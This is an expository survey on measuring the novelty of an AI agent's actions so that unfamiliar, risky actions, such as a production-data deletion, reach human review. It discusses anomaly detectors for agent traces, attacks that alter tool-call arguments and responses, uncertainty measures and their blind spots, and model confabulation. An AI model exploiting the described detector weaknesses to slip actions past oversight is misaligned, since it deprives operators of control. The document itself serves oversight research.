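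To test how much new compounds matter, Keysers and colleagues used a set of rules to generate 239,357 English questions, each with a matching database query. The task was to translate the question into the query. They split the questions into training and test sets in many ways, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 while varying compound divergence.

With a random split, three types of neural network translated 97% to 99% of the test questions correctly. On the splits with the highest compound divergence, about 0.7, they averaged 15% to 19%, even though they had learned from about 96,000 questions containing all the same atoms. Across all splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%. The training and test questions were still fairly similar on the surface.

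The divergence score alone does not determine difficulty. On one of the hardest splits, the networks got 29% to 37% right, far above their average, although that split's divergence was almost the same as the others'. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) confirmed this unevenness with a different kind of model, which analyses the grammar of a sentence. That model did better on new compounds, but its performance also fell as compound divergence rose.

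### What later models do

*-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell for networks designed to handle new combinations. *CompoST* (2025) describes the difficulty as consistent across model types, but the models it names, such as BERT, are much older and smaller than those behind current agents.

A combination missing from the demonstrations may still appear elsewhere in a large model's training data. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) discusses a test in which small models learn phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as the object of a sentence, then must interpret such phrases as the subject. Small models do badly, but language models pretrained on large amounts of text have no trouble, because that text included the structure.

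Moisio and colleagues also dispute that compound divergence explains the difficulty. They generated over a hundred variants of a small dataset of navigation commands, varying the number of different constructions in the training examples. Models trained on more varied constructions were better at interpreting new combinations. The researchers see this as contradicting the claim that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises.

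Adding successes to the record can raise $D_C$. If the record and the new work contain the same compounds in the same proportions, $D_C = 0$. If the record then doubles in size with successes of entirely different kinds, $p_k$ is halved for every compound in the new work, and $D_C$ rises to $1 - 0.5^{0.1} \approx 0.07$, although the record has lost nothing and the extra variety may have helped the agent. An operator would do better to list which compounds are missing than to rely on $D_C$.

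Compounds are easy to list for questions generated by known rules, but an agent's log has no such rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) solves a similar problem for human-written questions by taking the compounds from the structured output. If the output is "longest(river)", the atoms are "longest" and "river", and "longest(river)" is a compound. Tool calls have the same form, so "delete" and "production" could be atoms and "delete(production)" a compound.

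### The smallest new combination

Compound divergence compares sets of cases, whereas an operator usually has to judge one action. Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced a measure in 2012 that does this for *classical planning*, in which a program knows the effects of every action and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. It describes each state as a set of facts. As *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) defines it, the novelty of a state $s$ is the size of the smallest set of facts that are true together in $s$ but in no earlier state:

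$$w(s) = \min\{\,|t| : t \subseteq s \text{ and } t \not\subseteq s' \text{ for every earlier state } s'\,\}$$

A smaller number means greater novelty. A state with a new fact scores 1, and a state whose facts have all occurred before, but include two that have never occurred together, scores 2. If every combination of its facts has occurred before, the state is not new.

The same calculation works for actions if we compare them with past successes. Suppose the record contains two kinds:

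- delete, test server, unlinked folder
- read, production server, linked folder

Deletion A is "delete, production server, linked folder". Each fact has occurred before, but "delete" and "production server" have never occurred together, so A scores 2. If the agent later deletes an unlinked folder on production and a linked folder on the test server without trouble, every pair in A becomes familiar. A then scores 3 because only the full combination is new, but it would still destroy the live data.

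Deletion B scores 1 if "uses a script" is one of the facts, because no past success includes it. The measure then ranks B as more novel than A. If the operator leaves that fact out, B matches the old deletions exactly and doesn't count as new.

Planners use novelty to limit how many states they search. The search algorithm IW($k$) discards every state whose novelty score is above $k$, so with $N$ possible facts it expands at most on the order of $N^k$ states. The *width* of a problem is, roughly, the smallest $k$ for which IW($k$) can find a shortest solution. According to *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), which applies the idea to searches run by a language model, most planning problems with a single goal have a width of at most two.

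An operator can't assume that harmful combinations are equally small, but checking larger ones soon produces too many alerts. Suppose each action has 20 fields with ten possible values each. That allows 19,000 pairs of facts and 1.14 million triples. A single action contains 1,140 triples, so 500 actions can cover at most 570,000, half of the total. A rule that flagged every new triple could stop much routine work.

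### Comparing an agent's runs with its past runs

System-call windows worked partly because a program's code is fixed, so its calls tend to occur in the same order. A language-model agent chooses its steps anew on each run, and many orders may be equally good.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) handles new sequences of familiar steps by splitting runs into smaller units. One of its test agents helps patients at a clinic by looking up their symptoms, analysing the description and then consulting tools for individual departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent needs to consult both orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order.

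TraceAegis learns this from a log of normal runs. It sorts the tools into levels, where tools on one level lead to tools on the next and tools on the same level can run in any order. It then splits the patient's run into two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. A run that visits the departments in the opposite order gives the same two units, so TraceAegis does not treat it as new.

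A language model then summarises the conditions under which each kind of unit occurred. If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopaedics, they become the conditions for that referral. A new run must pass two checks. Its units must have appeared before, and their conditions must hold. The first check measures novelty directly, while the second is less reliable because it depends on how broadly the language model words the conditions.

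Deletion A would pass the first check because its tools run in the usual order. The second check would catch it if the summary included "on the test server", but not if it contained only "the folder is an expired backup".

The levels could also hide the dangerous swap in the six-call example. If one logged run deleted a folder before verifying the copy and happened to succeed, TraceAegis might place both steps on the same level and stop checking their order. The effect could last, because by design later runs can add to the relationships TraceAegis has learned but never cancel them.

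Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half the abnormal runs used a new sequence of tools. The other half used a familiar sequence with content that did not fit, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. They measured performance with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) and *recall* (the share of abnormal runs detected).

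The best F1 was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. Asking the same language models directly to identify abnormal runs gave scores of 0.850 and 0.648. Splitting runs into units mattered most. Without it, the clinic score fell to 0.756 with one model and 0.499 with another, while removing the conditions lowered it only to about 0.9.

The reported figures imply that about half the test runs were abnormal, so precision is higher than it would be in a log where abnormal runs are rare. In a separate test on a company's system for finding software vulnerabilities, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs whose sequence the company's testers had altered. The company's system follows a fixed five-stage workflow, so its normal runs are probably much easier to describe than those of an agent with varied work.

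### Learning known kinds of error

Other detectors learn from examples of bad runs and do not measure novelty. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such examples by inserting errors into good runs from 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming and web browsing. In the altered runs, the agent reasoned wrongly, used the wrong tool, took unnecessary steps, or carried on when the task was impossible or already finished. A language model then wrote the rest of each run to follow from the error.

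This produced 31,742 bad runs, which the researchers paired with the originals and used to train a small language model as a verifier. On runs it had not seen, the verifier reached an F1 of 81.8%, averaged over good and bad runs, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. It both identified the first wrong step and described the error correctly in 53.8% of the bad runs, while no untrained model did so in more than about 9%.

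Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier without any physical tasks (those in which an agent acts in a simulated environment), then tested it on them. Its F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as with full training, but it scored only 38.3% at locating the error, compared with 52.5% with full training. This is good evidence that the verifier can recognise these kinds of error in new settings, but it doesn't show that it can recognise new kinds of error. The errors were also artificial, and the untrained models used for comparison had at most eight billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that the verifier outperforms the strongest current models.

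Because the verifier has no access to the agent's record, it should flag a pointless loop even if the operations agent has repeated it a hundred times, and pass a sensible sequence the agent has never tried. It is therefore useful for finding errors but unsuitable for deciding how far past successes support a new action.

### What to include, and how to test it

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) studied which information a detector needs. The traffic came from agents using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed tool-call arguments, responses or both. Zavrak trained detectors on labelled normal and attacked sessions, so they too learned known kinds of attack.

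AUROC was 0.640 with only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments. It rose to 0.917 for a neural network that used embeddings of the arguments and responses and also modelled the links between calls. A simpler method that ignored those links and used the mean and maximum of the embeddings over the session reached 0.975. In this dataset, the content of the calls was far more informative than the structure of the sequence, partly because the attacks changed the content and mostly left the structure unchanged.

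These scores depend heavily on how the researcher splits the data. In a random split, sessions from the same task appear in both training and testing, so a detector can learn which tools go with which task instead of what an attack looks like. When Zavrak kept the tasks separate, AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.640 without content and from 0.992 to 0.891 with it. The networks in the question-translation experiments also did very well on a random split but failed on new combinations.

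Performance was also much lower on a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, where the best AUROC was 0.784. In the main dataset, every attacked session came from one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned that model's writing style. Zavrak found that tool names and lengths did not reveal which model had produced a session, but this check did not cover the embeddings.

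The results by attack type are the most relevant to deletion A. In one test run, the neural network detected 87% of sessions in which both arguments and responses had changed, but only 37% of the 57 sessions in which just the arguments had changed. As with A, one changed argument barely moves the embedding. The detector also needs the complete session, so it might help someone investigate A afterwards, but it could not stop the deletion.

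## How novelty differs from uncertainty

An agent can be unsure about an action it has taken a thousand times and confident about one it has never taken, so measuring its uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether an action is new. To measure novelty, an operator still has to compare the action with something else, as the scores in the last two sections do.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

More data would remove *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. Suppose that restarting a service works half the time, for reasons nobody can observe. After 1,000 restarts, the operator knows that the success rate is close to 50% but still can't predict whether the next restart will work. If nobody has ever restarted a service, the success rate itself is unknown, but a few dozen attempts would give a fair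 estimate.

Researchers usually separate the two with *entropy*, which measures how spread out a prediction is. If an action succeeds with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. That is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[y; w \mid x, D]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

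Here $x$ is the new case, $y$ its outcome, $D$ the data and $w$ the model's parameters. The last term, the *mutual information*, is how much knowing the right parameters would reduce our uncertainty about the outcome.

In practice, we can train an *emsemble* of several models on the same data from different random starts. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of their individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. In this invented example, four models predict the chance that an action will succeed.

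| Action | Predictions | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the unreliable service | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Use a new database tool | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Delete another folder on the test server | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Deletion A | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The average prediction is 50% for both the restart and the database tool, so their total uncertainty is the same. Only the split shows that the models' predictions agree for the restart and differ for the tool. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) makes the usual argument that the epistemic part is useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs because it isolates the uncertainty that more data could remove. ThriftyDAgger, a robot-learning method covered in the next section, uses ensemble disagreement as its novelty score.

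Deletion A shows how this can fail. All four models learned from the same log, in which deletions nearly always succeed, so they all predict that A will succeed on the production server too. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the log covers A.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, find inconsistencies in both of the formula's measures and question whether total uncertainty is the sum of the two. For example, suppose we have no evidence about an action and treat every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The formula then gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. That epistemic score is lower than the database tool's, even though the models had learned something about that tool.

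*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can reduce. It also argues that training can destroy an ensemble's epistemic signal even when the training correctly rewards accurate predictions.

The definition also doesn't specify which data would help. For A, checking the folder's links once would resolve more uncertainty than any number of further test-server deletions. Similarly, an outcome that looks random may depend on something the log doesn't record. If the unreliable service fails to restart whenever another job has locked a file, an operator who starts logging the lock can predict the failures.

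### New or familiar, sure or unsure

An action can be new or familiar to the agent, and the agent's model can have high or low uncertainty about it. Each of the four combinations calls for a different response.

| | Model is sure | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Another deletion on the test server: the agent acts alone. | Restarting the unreliable service: the agent goes ahead if it has a fallback, and otherwise asks. |
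| **New** | Deletion A: the agent lists everything the deletion would remove and asks a person. | First use of the database tool: the agent tries it on a copy and asks if the result is unclear. |

Gathering evidence helps with the database tool but not with the restart, where the agent can only prepare for failure. If the agent is unsure because the instruction is ambiguous, for example when two folders fit the description "the old backup", it should ask which one the user means.

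The most dangerous case is a new action that the agent is sure about, because a rule that stops the agent only when it is unsure will allow the action. Novelty therefore has to be checked against the record of the agent's demonstrated experience.

Prijatelj and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on identifying information, connect novelty to a *misspecified* set of hypotheses, meaning that none of the explanations under consideration fits. Ordinary uncertainty is spread over explanations the model already has. They illustrate this by adding an outcome, "?", to the known ones. Suppose the operations agent's predictor has only two outcomes, "the folder disappears" and "the command returns an error". Its two probabilities must add up to 1, so even if it correctly predicts with 98% confidence that the folder will disappear, it has no way to represent the loss of live data.

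### Do detection methods answer the wrong questions?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a similar mismatch undermines the most popular ways of detecting unfamiliar images. These methods use a classifier trained on familiar classes. They score each new image either by the classifier's uncertainty or by the distance between the image's *features*, the internal numbers from which the classifier computes its answer, and those of the training images.

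Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty is the wrong measure of novelty, because it reflects a classifier's doubt about which known label fits an image, not whether the image comes from a new source. A familiar image can be hard to label. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, show several objects at once, and classifiers were much less certain about these. When Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could separate these photographs from pictures of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

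A model can also be confident when it mislabels a new kind of image. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger models had the same problem with pictures of striped textures. Li and colleagues tested a standard score, the probability of the most likely label, across 14 models and three sets of new images. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, an average of 66.5% of the new ones passed too.

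The same failure occurred in text. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on familiar material. With the same kind of threshold, it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering dataset.

On feature distance, they argue that a classifier learns only the features it needs for its own classes. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

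This could easily happen to the operations agent. Every logged deletion took place on the test server, so the server's name doesn't help predict which two of the 120 failed. Nothing in the log would train a predictor to distinguish between servers, so it may give A almost the same features as the old deletions.

Li and colleagues trained an *oracle* for each of four ImageNet models to find out how much of the error comes from the features. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and new images, so it has information that no real detector would have. On difficult sets, it still could not separate some new images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as a floor for any method that uses those features, although a more flexible oracle might have done somewhat better.

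Features irrelevant to the comparison caused another part of the error. Li and colleagues used the new images to find a smaller set of directions in which those images differed from the familiar ones, and measured Mahalanobis distance only along those directions. AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on others, and an operator does not know in advance what the next new case will look like.

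Li and colleagues also tested using epistemic uncertainty alone. With unlimited data about familiar classes, a model's epistemic uncertainty about its parameters falls to zero, even though images of unfamiliar classes still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training data grew, until it was close to that of a single model with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. By the same logic, a longer log of test-server deletions would make the members of an ensemble agree more closely about A.

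Training on unfamiliar examples helps only if they resemble the unfamiliar cases that come later. One network learned to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", a class trained on cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the classes it had learned to recognise. Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a broad set of outside images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new image, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. An agent would be less useful to its operator in a similar way if it became hesitant about deletions that differ from familiar ones only in their wording.

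### How good is the reply from larger models?

The best defence of these methods is that a score can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from novelty, as long as it ranks new cases above familiar ones. A model trained on three classes has poor features, but one trained on a vast range of images must learn many more distinctions, including ones its final task does not require.

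Li and colleagues' own results partly support this. Across 54 models, the more accurate ones on ImageNet were generally also better at detecting new classes. On one difficult set of new images, a small network misclassified 85% as familiar, while a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data misclassified 45%, using the same score and threshold rule. Combining uncertainty with feature distance also helped on images very unlike the familiar ones, such as close-ups of textures. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining is useful.

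They conclude that scale has not removed the problem. The oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest model, and the best practical method did worse. Some of the improvement may be misleading, because several of the best models had seen the supposedly new images during pretraining.

The reply shows that the dog example exaggerates how badly a large modern model would do, but a 45% miss rate is still far too high for deciding whether an agent may delete data unsupervised. Pretraining also doesn't help with A if the description of the action leaves out the link.

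To use the oracle as a practical test, an operator could write, but not run, a few hundred commands that would damage production, then train a classifier to separate their embeddings from those of the logged successes. If even that classifier fails on held-out commands, the operator should change how commands are described rather than look for a better distance formula.

### The noisy television

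Prediction error is another common stand-in for novelty, and it fails when a familiar source is unpredictable. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained game-playing agents whose only reward was surprise:

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is an embedding of its next observation. An agent that predicts the next observation well receives little reward, so it should move on to places it does not yet know. Even though the agents never received the game's score as a reward, they scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the embedding.

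Suppose a maze contains a television that switches at random between 1,000 equally likely channels. Even a perfect model of the television gives each channel a probability of 1/1,000, so every switch rewards the agent with $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of surprise, no matter how long it has been watching. The corridors become predictable after a few visits and stop yielding reward, so the agent does best by staying in front of the television. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in a simulated maze where the agent controlled the television and could use it to gain reward without making progress.

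*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The remedy was to reward prediction errors only if they shrink over time. Errors about a new corridor shrink as the agent learns, but errors about the television do not. A later remedy was to predict only the features that the agent's actions can affect. This works if the television changes by itself, but it fails if the agent has a remote control, because pressing the button then changes the picture at random.

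Random network distillation, described earlier, can also reward an agent for watching random pictures. Its predictor learns to copy a fixed network and never has to predict the future, but each random picture is still a new input to copy. In tests in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents using this method spent more time watching the television than agents using the paper's modified version. Only the modified version did better than an agent with no curiosity reward.

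*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tries to separate noise from novelty by having the model also form a representation of each outcome after it occurs. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to rewarding learning progress, but still describes reliable exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

The operations agent could also face the noisy-television problem. Suppose it runs a health check every hour, and the response times vary at random. A score based on prediction error would flag the check as novel even after 1,000 runs. Counting the runs would avoid this, because a count does not depend on how predictable the results are. Measuring learning progress would also work, but it requires repeated attempts, so it cannot be used to assess an action before the agent has tried it.

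### Features that signal a known name

Language models also have internal signals of what is familiar from their training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals with *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

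For all four types of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The feature for unknown names responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", for example. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

They then changed the strength of these features to see whether the model relied on them. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer almost every question in a test on unknown names. When they altered the model so it could no longer use that feature, it declined far less often. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

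Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in a related chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and its activation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.732. The signal for recognising a name therefore seems at least partly separate from the signal for being likely to answer correctly, although the researchers looked for them in different ways.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. By default, some active features lead the model to say it doesn't have enough information, so it declines to answer when asked about an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin. A known name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress this response, and the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated these features for Batkin, the model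 claimed that he plays chess.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. According to Anthropic, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the known-name features can still suppress the default refusal, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

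An agent could make the same mistake about software. If a company calls its billing system "Mercury", a name that appears often in the model's training data, the model might recognise the name and confidently fill in details about some other Mercury. This is only a plausible extension, because the experiments tested questions about facts, not actions. But even a perfect recognition signal would reflect only what the model was trained on, so an operator could not use it to find out whether the agent had ever worked on this company's Mercury.

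### Uncertainty over whole runs

A single prediction is also a poor unit for measuring an agent's uncertainty, because an agent may take dozens of steps and can ruin the task at any of them. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (August 2026) tested whether uncertainty measures designed for single answers can predict the failure of whole runs, or *trajectories*. They used five language models and 478 simulated tasks from four sets. Most of the tasks involved customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company.

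For each task, they recorded one run in which the model always chose its most likely next word, then sampled three more with some randomness. They compared the extra runs with the original in three ways:

- whether the agent's final messages contradicted each other
- whether the runs used the same types of action
- whether the runs reached the same outcome, according to another language model that read both transcripts

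One of the best scores compares the sets of action types in two runs, ignoring order and repetition. It divides the number of types the runs share by the number that appear in either. If the original run used "list", "inspect" and "delete", a sampled run that uses the same three types scores 1. A run with "list", "inspect" and "ask" shares two types out of four and scores 0.5, and a run with only "list" and "delete" scores 2/3. The agent's overall consistency is the average of these three scores, 0.72.

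Bouchard and Chauhan also tested two approaches that need no extra runs. One uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of each action, and the other asks the model whether its run succeeded. AUROC here is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one.

| Source of the score | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
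| Word probabilities | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Model's judgement of its own run | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of final messages | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement of action types | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement of outcomes | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The averages overstate the performance an operator would get, because they use the best-performing version of each approach for every combination of model and task set, while an operator would have to choose a version beforehand. Selecting the best version afterwards also favours approaches with many versions, so the 0.686 for agreement of outcomes, which had one version, may be more impressive than the 0.705 for action types, which had four.

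Word probabilities were especially unreliable. For one model on the telecoms tasks, averaging a score over all the steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, but using only the first step gave 0.228, so the model was usually more confident at the first step of runs that failed. In the full comparison, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5. Some of this is noise, since the airline set had only 50 tasks, but for 21 of the results the whole 95% interval was below 0.5.

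Agreement between runs can also mislead. On the telecoms tasks, one model succeeded only 11% of the time, and agreement of outcomes had an AUROC of 0.342. Most comparisons were between two failed runs, which can still have matching outcomes.

Every kind of agreement measure would probably miss deletion A. If all four runs make the same deletion on the production server, their final messages, action types and outcomes all match. The action-type scores ignore arguments, so they would not change even if one run chose the test server instead. Bouchard and Chauhan aimed to predict failure, not novelty, and their consistency scores do not use an agent's past successes.

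Timing is also a problem, because all these scores describe completed runs. Bouchard and Chauhan tried something closer to what an operator needs by keeping the run so far fixed and resampling only the next action. With one model on the airline tasks, the AUROC reached at most 0.588. Whole runs give a stronger signal, but to get it the operator would have to run the task several times on a copy of the production server. If the copy included the link to live data, the operator could reject A after one run by checking what had disappeared.

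## How novelty differs from risk

Deletion A is dangerous because it destroys live data, and it would be just as dangerous if the agent had done it a hundred times before. It happens to be both new and risky, but many actions are only one of the two.

Suppose the operations agent lists the scheduled jobs on the production server. It has never run that command there, but the command only reads data, so a failure would waste a few seconds. The agent also changes the payment system's password every month. It has done this 40 times without a mistake, but a single slip would stop every sale until somebody fixed it.

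*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives similar examples from robotics, such as moving a fork close to a person's mouth or placing an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours. A robot may have made these movements many times, but they leave little room for error.

### When thin evidence matters

Novelty limits the evidence about an action's risk. When few past successes are comparable to the action, a wide range of failure rates remains plausible. Under the bound used earlier for clean runs, five comparable successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, while 118 lower that limit to 2.5%.

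Whether the width of this range matters depends on the cost of failure. Suppose a person takes 10 minutes to check a proposed action and always catches a mistake. If the action fails with probability $p$ and a failure costs $C$ minutes, the check is worthwhile when

$$pC > 10, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{10}{C}$$

Suppose an agent is considering two equally novel actions, each with five comparable successes and no failures. The first compresses an old log file on the test server. If it goes wrong, an engineer can restore the original in five minutes, so a 10-minute check would waste time even if the action always failed.

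The second removes a column from the production customer table. The company has no copy of the data, and collecting it again would take 1,000 hours of work. The check is now worthwhile if the failure rate is above 1 in 6,000. By the rule of three, the agent would need about 18,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate that high.

Novelty makes the most difference when the harm from a mistake is between these extremes. For example, suppose the agent changes the time of a nightly report, and a mistake would waste two hours.

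| Action | Cost of a failure | Check if failure rate exceeds | After 5 clean successes | After 118 clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress a test log | 5 minutes | Never worth checking | Act alone | Act alone |
| Reschedule a report | 2 hours | 8.3% | Ask | Act alone |
| Remove a production column | 1,000 hours | 0.017% | Ask | Ask |

The table cautiously uses the highest plausible failure rate. An operator who wants to minimise average cost would use an average estimate instead. With the uniform prior described earlier, that estimate is 14% after five clean successes and 0.8% after 118, and all six decisions stay the same.

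This calculation depends on the operator knowing how much harm a failure would do, but that can also be unclear when an action is new. The two failed deletions on the test server might have taken a few minutes each to fix. If the operator estimated the harm from that record, a failure of A would look minor.

### How railways judge a change

Railways in the European Union have a procedure that treats novelty and consequence separately. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) defines risk as the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents together with the severity of the harm. When a company or manufacturer proposes a change that affects safety, it must decide whether the change is significant, unless a national rule already settles the question. It makes this decision by expert judgement, using six criteria:

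- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
- **Novelty:** what is innovative in the railway sector and what is new for the organisation making the change.
- **Complexity** of the change.
- **Monitoring:** whether anyone would be unable to monitor the change throughout the system's life and intervene.
- **Reversibility:** whether it would be impossible to return to the earlier system.
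- **Additionality:** how significant the change is in light of recent safety-related changes that nobody judged significant.

A significant change requires a full risk management process and an independent assessment. If the change is not significant, the company only has to document the reasons for its decision. The company can skip the risk management process for a completely new design that has no effect on safety, but may need it for a familiar kind of change if the worst outcome would be terrible. The regulation sets no weights or cut-offs for the criteria, so two experts could reach different decisions about the same change.

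Several of these criteria would help in assessing an agent's actions, although the regulation covers changes to a system, not single actions. Using the credible worst case avoids estimating potential harm from the record. For a deletion on a production server, the worst case includes losing live data, even if nobody knows about the link.

It also helps to distinguish actions that are new to the organisation from actions that are new to the whole sector. Deleting backups in production is new for the operations agent but routine at other companies, so the operator can adopt their precautions. An action that nobody had tried before would have no established precautions.

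Additionality deals with gradual drift. Suppose the agent deletes folders on the test server, then on a staging server, then on a little-used production server, and finally proposes A. Each step may be close to the previous success, so a nearest-neighbour score stays low. Comparing A with the actions a person last reviewed would show how far the agent had moved.

### A robot that scores both

Hoque and colleagues built an early system that scores novelty and risk separately to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robot first learns by imitating a person, then works by itself. When either score is too high, it hands control to the person and learns from what the person does.

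To score novelty, the system trains several policies, each on a different random sample of the person's demonstrations. Each policy proposes an action, which is a list of numbers such as how far to move and turn. The novelty score is the variance of each number across the policies, averaged over the numbers.

The risk score is

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is an estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, discounted for delay. If the robot is certain to reach the goal in $T$ steps, the true value of $Q$ is $\gamma^T$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and 50 steps to go, that is 0.61, so the risk is 0.39 even though the robot cannot fail. The score therefore mixes the chance of failure with the distance from the goal. It also leaves out harm, since dropping an object and breaking the robot's arm both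 count only as failing to reach the goal.

The robot asks for help if

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{Risk}(s,a) > \beta$$

A novel state triggers a request whatever its risk score, so the risk score affects the decision only in familiar states. The system learns its risk estimates from states that the robot or the person has visited, and Hoque and colleagues trust the estimates only near those states. Deletion A shows why this is sensible. Weighting past outcomes by similarity of wording gave A an estimated success rate of 97.5%, and a risk score based on that estimate would be only 0.025.

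The person chooses how often the robot may interrupt them, such as on 1% of steps, and the system sets each threshold, $\delta$ and $\beta$, so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited exceed it. The robot takes back control when its intended action is close to the person's and its risk score is below the median for past states. This stricter limit on risk stops control from switching back and forth.

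### What the peg-insertion test found

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg, and both steps are easy to get wrong. Every version of the system started from 30 demonstrations and then trained with a person available to help. Hoque and colleagues tested each trained robot alone and with help. They also removed the novelty score and the risk score one at a time, but did not test a version with both removed.

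| What triggers a request for help | Successes alone | Successes with help | Requests per successful run with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
| The person decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 |

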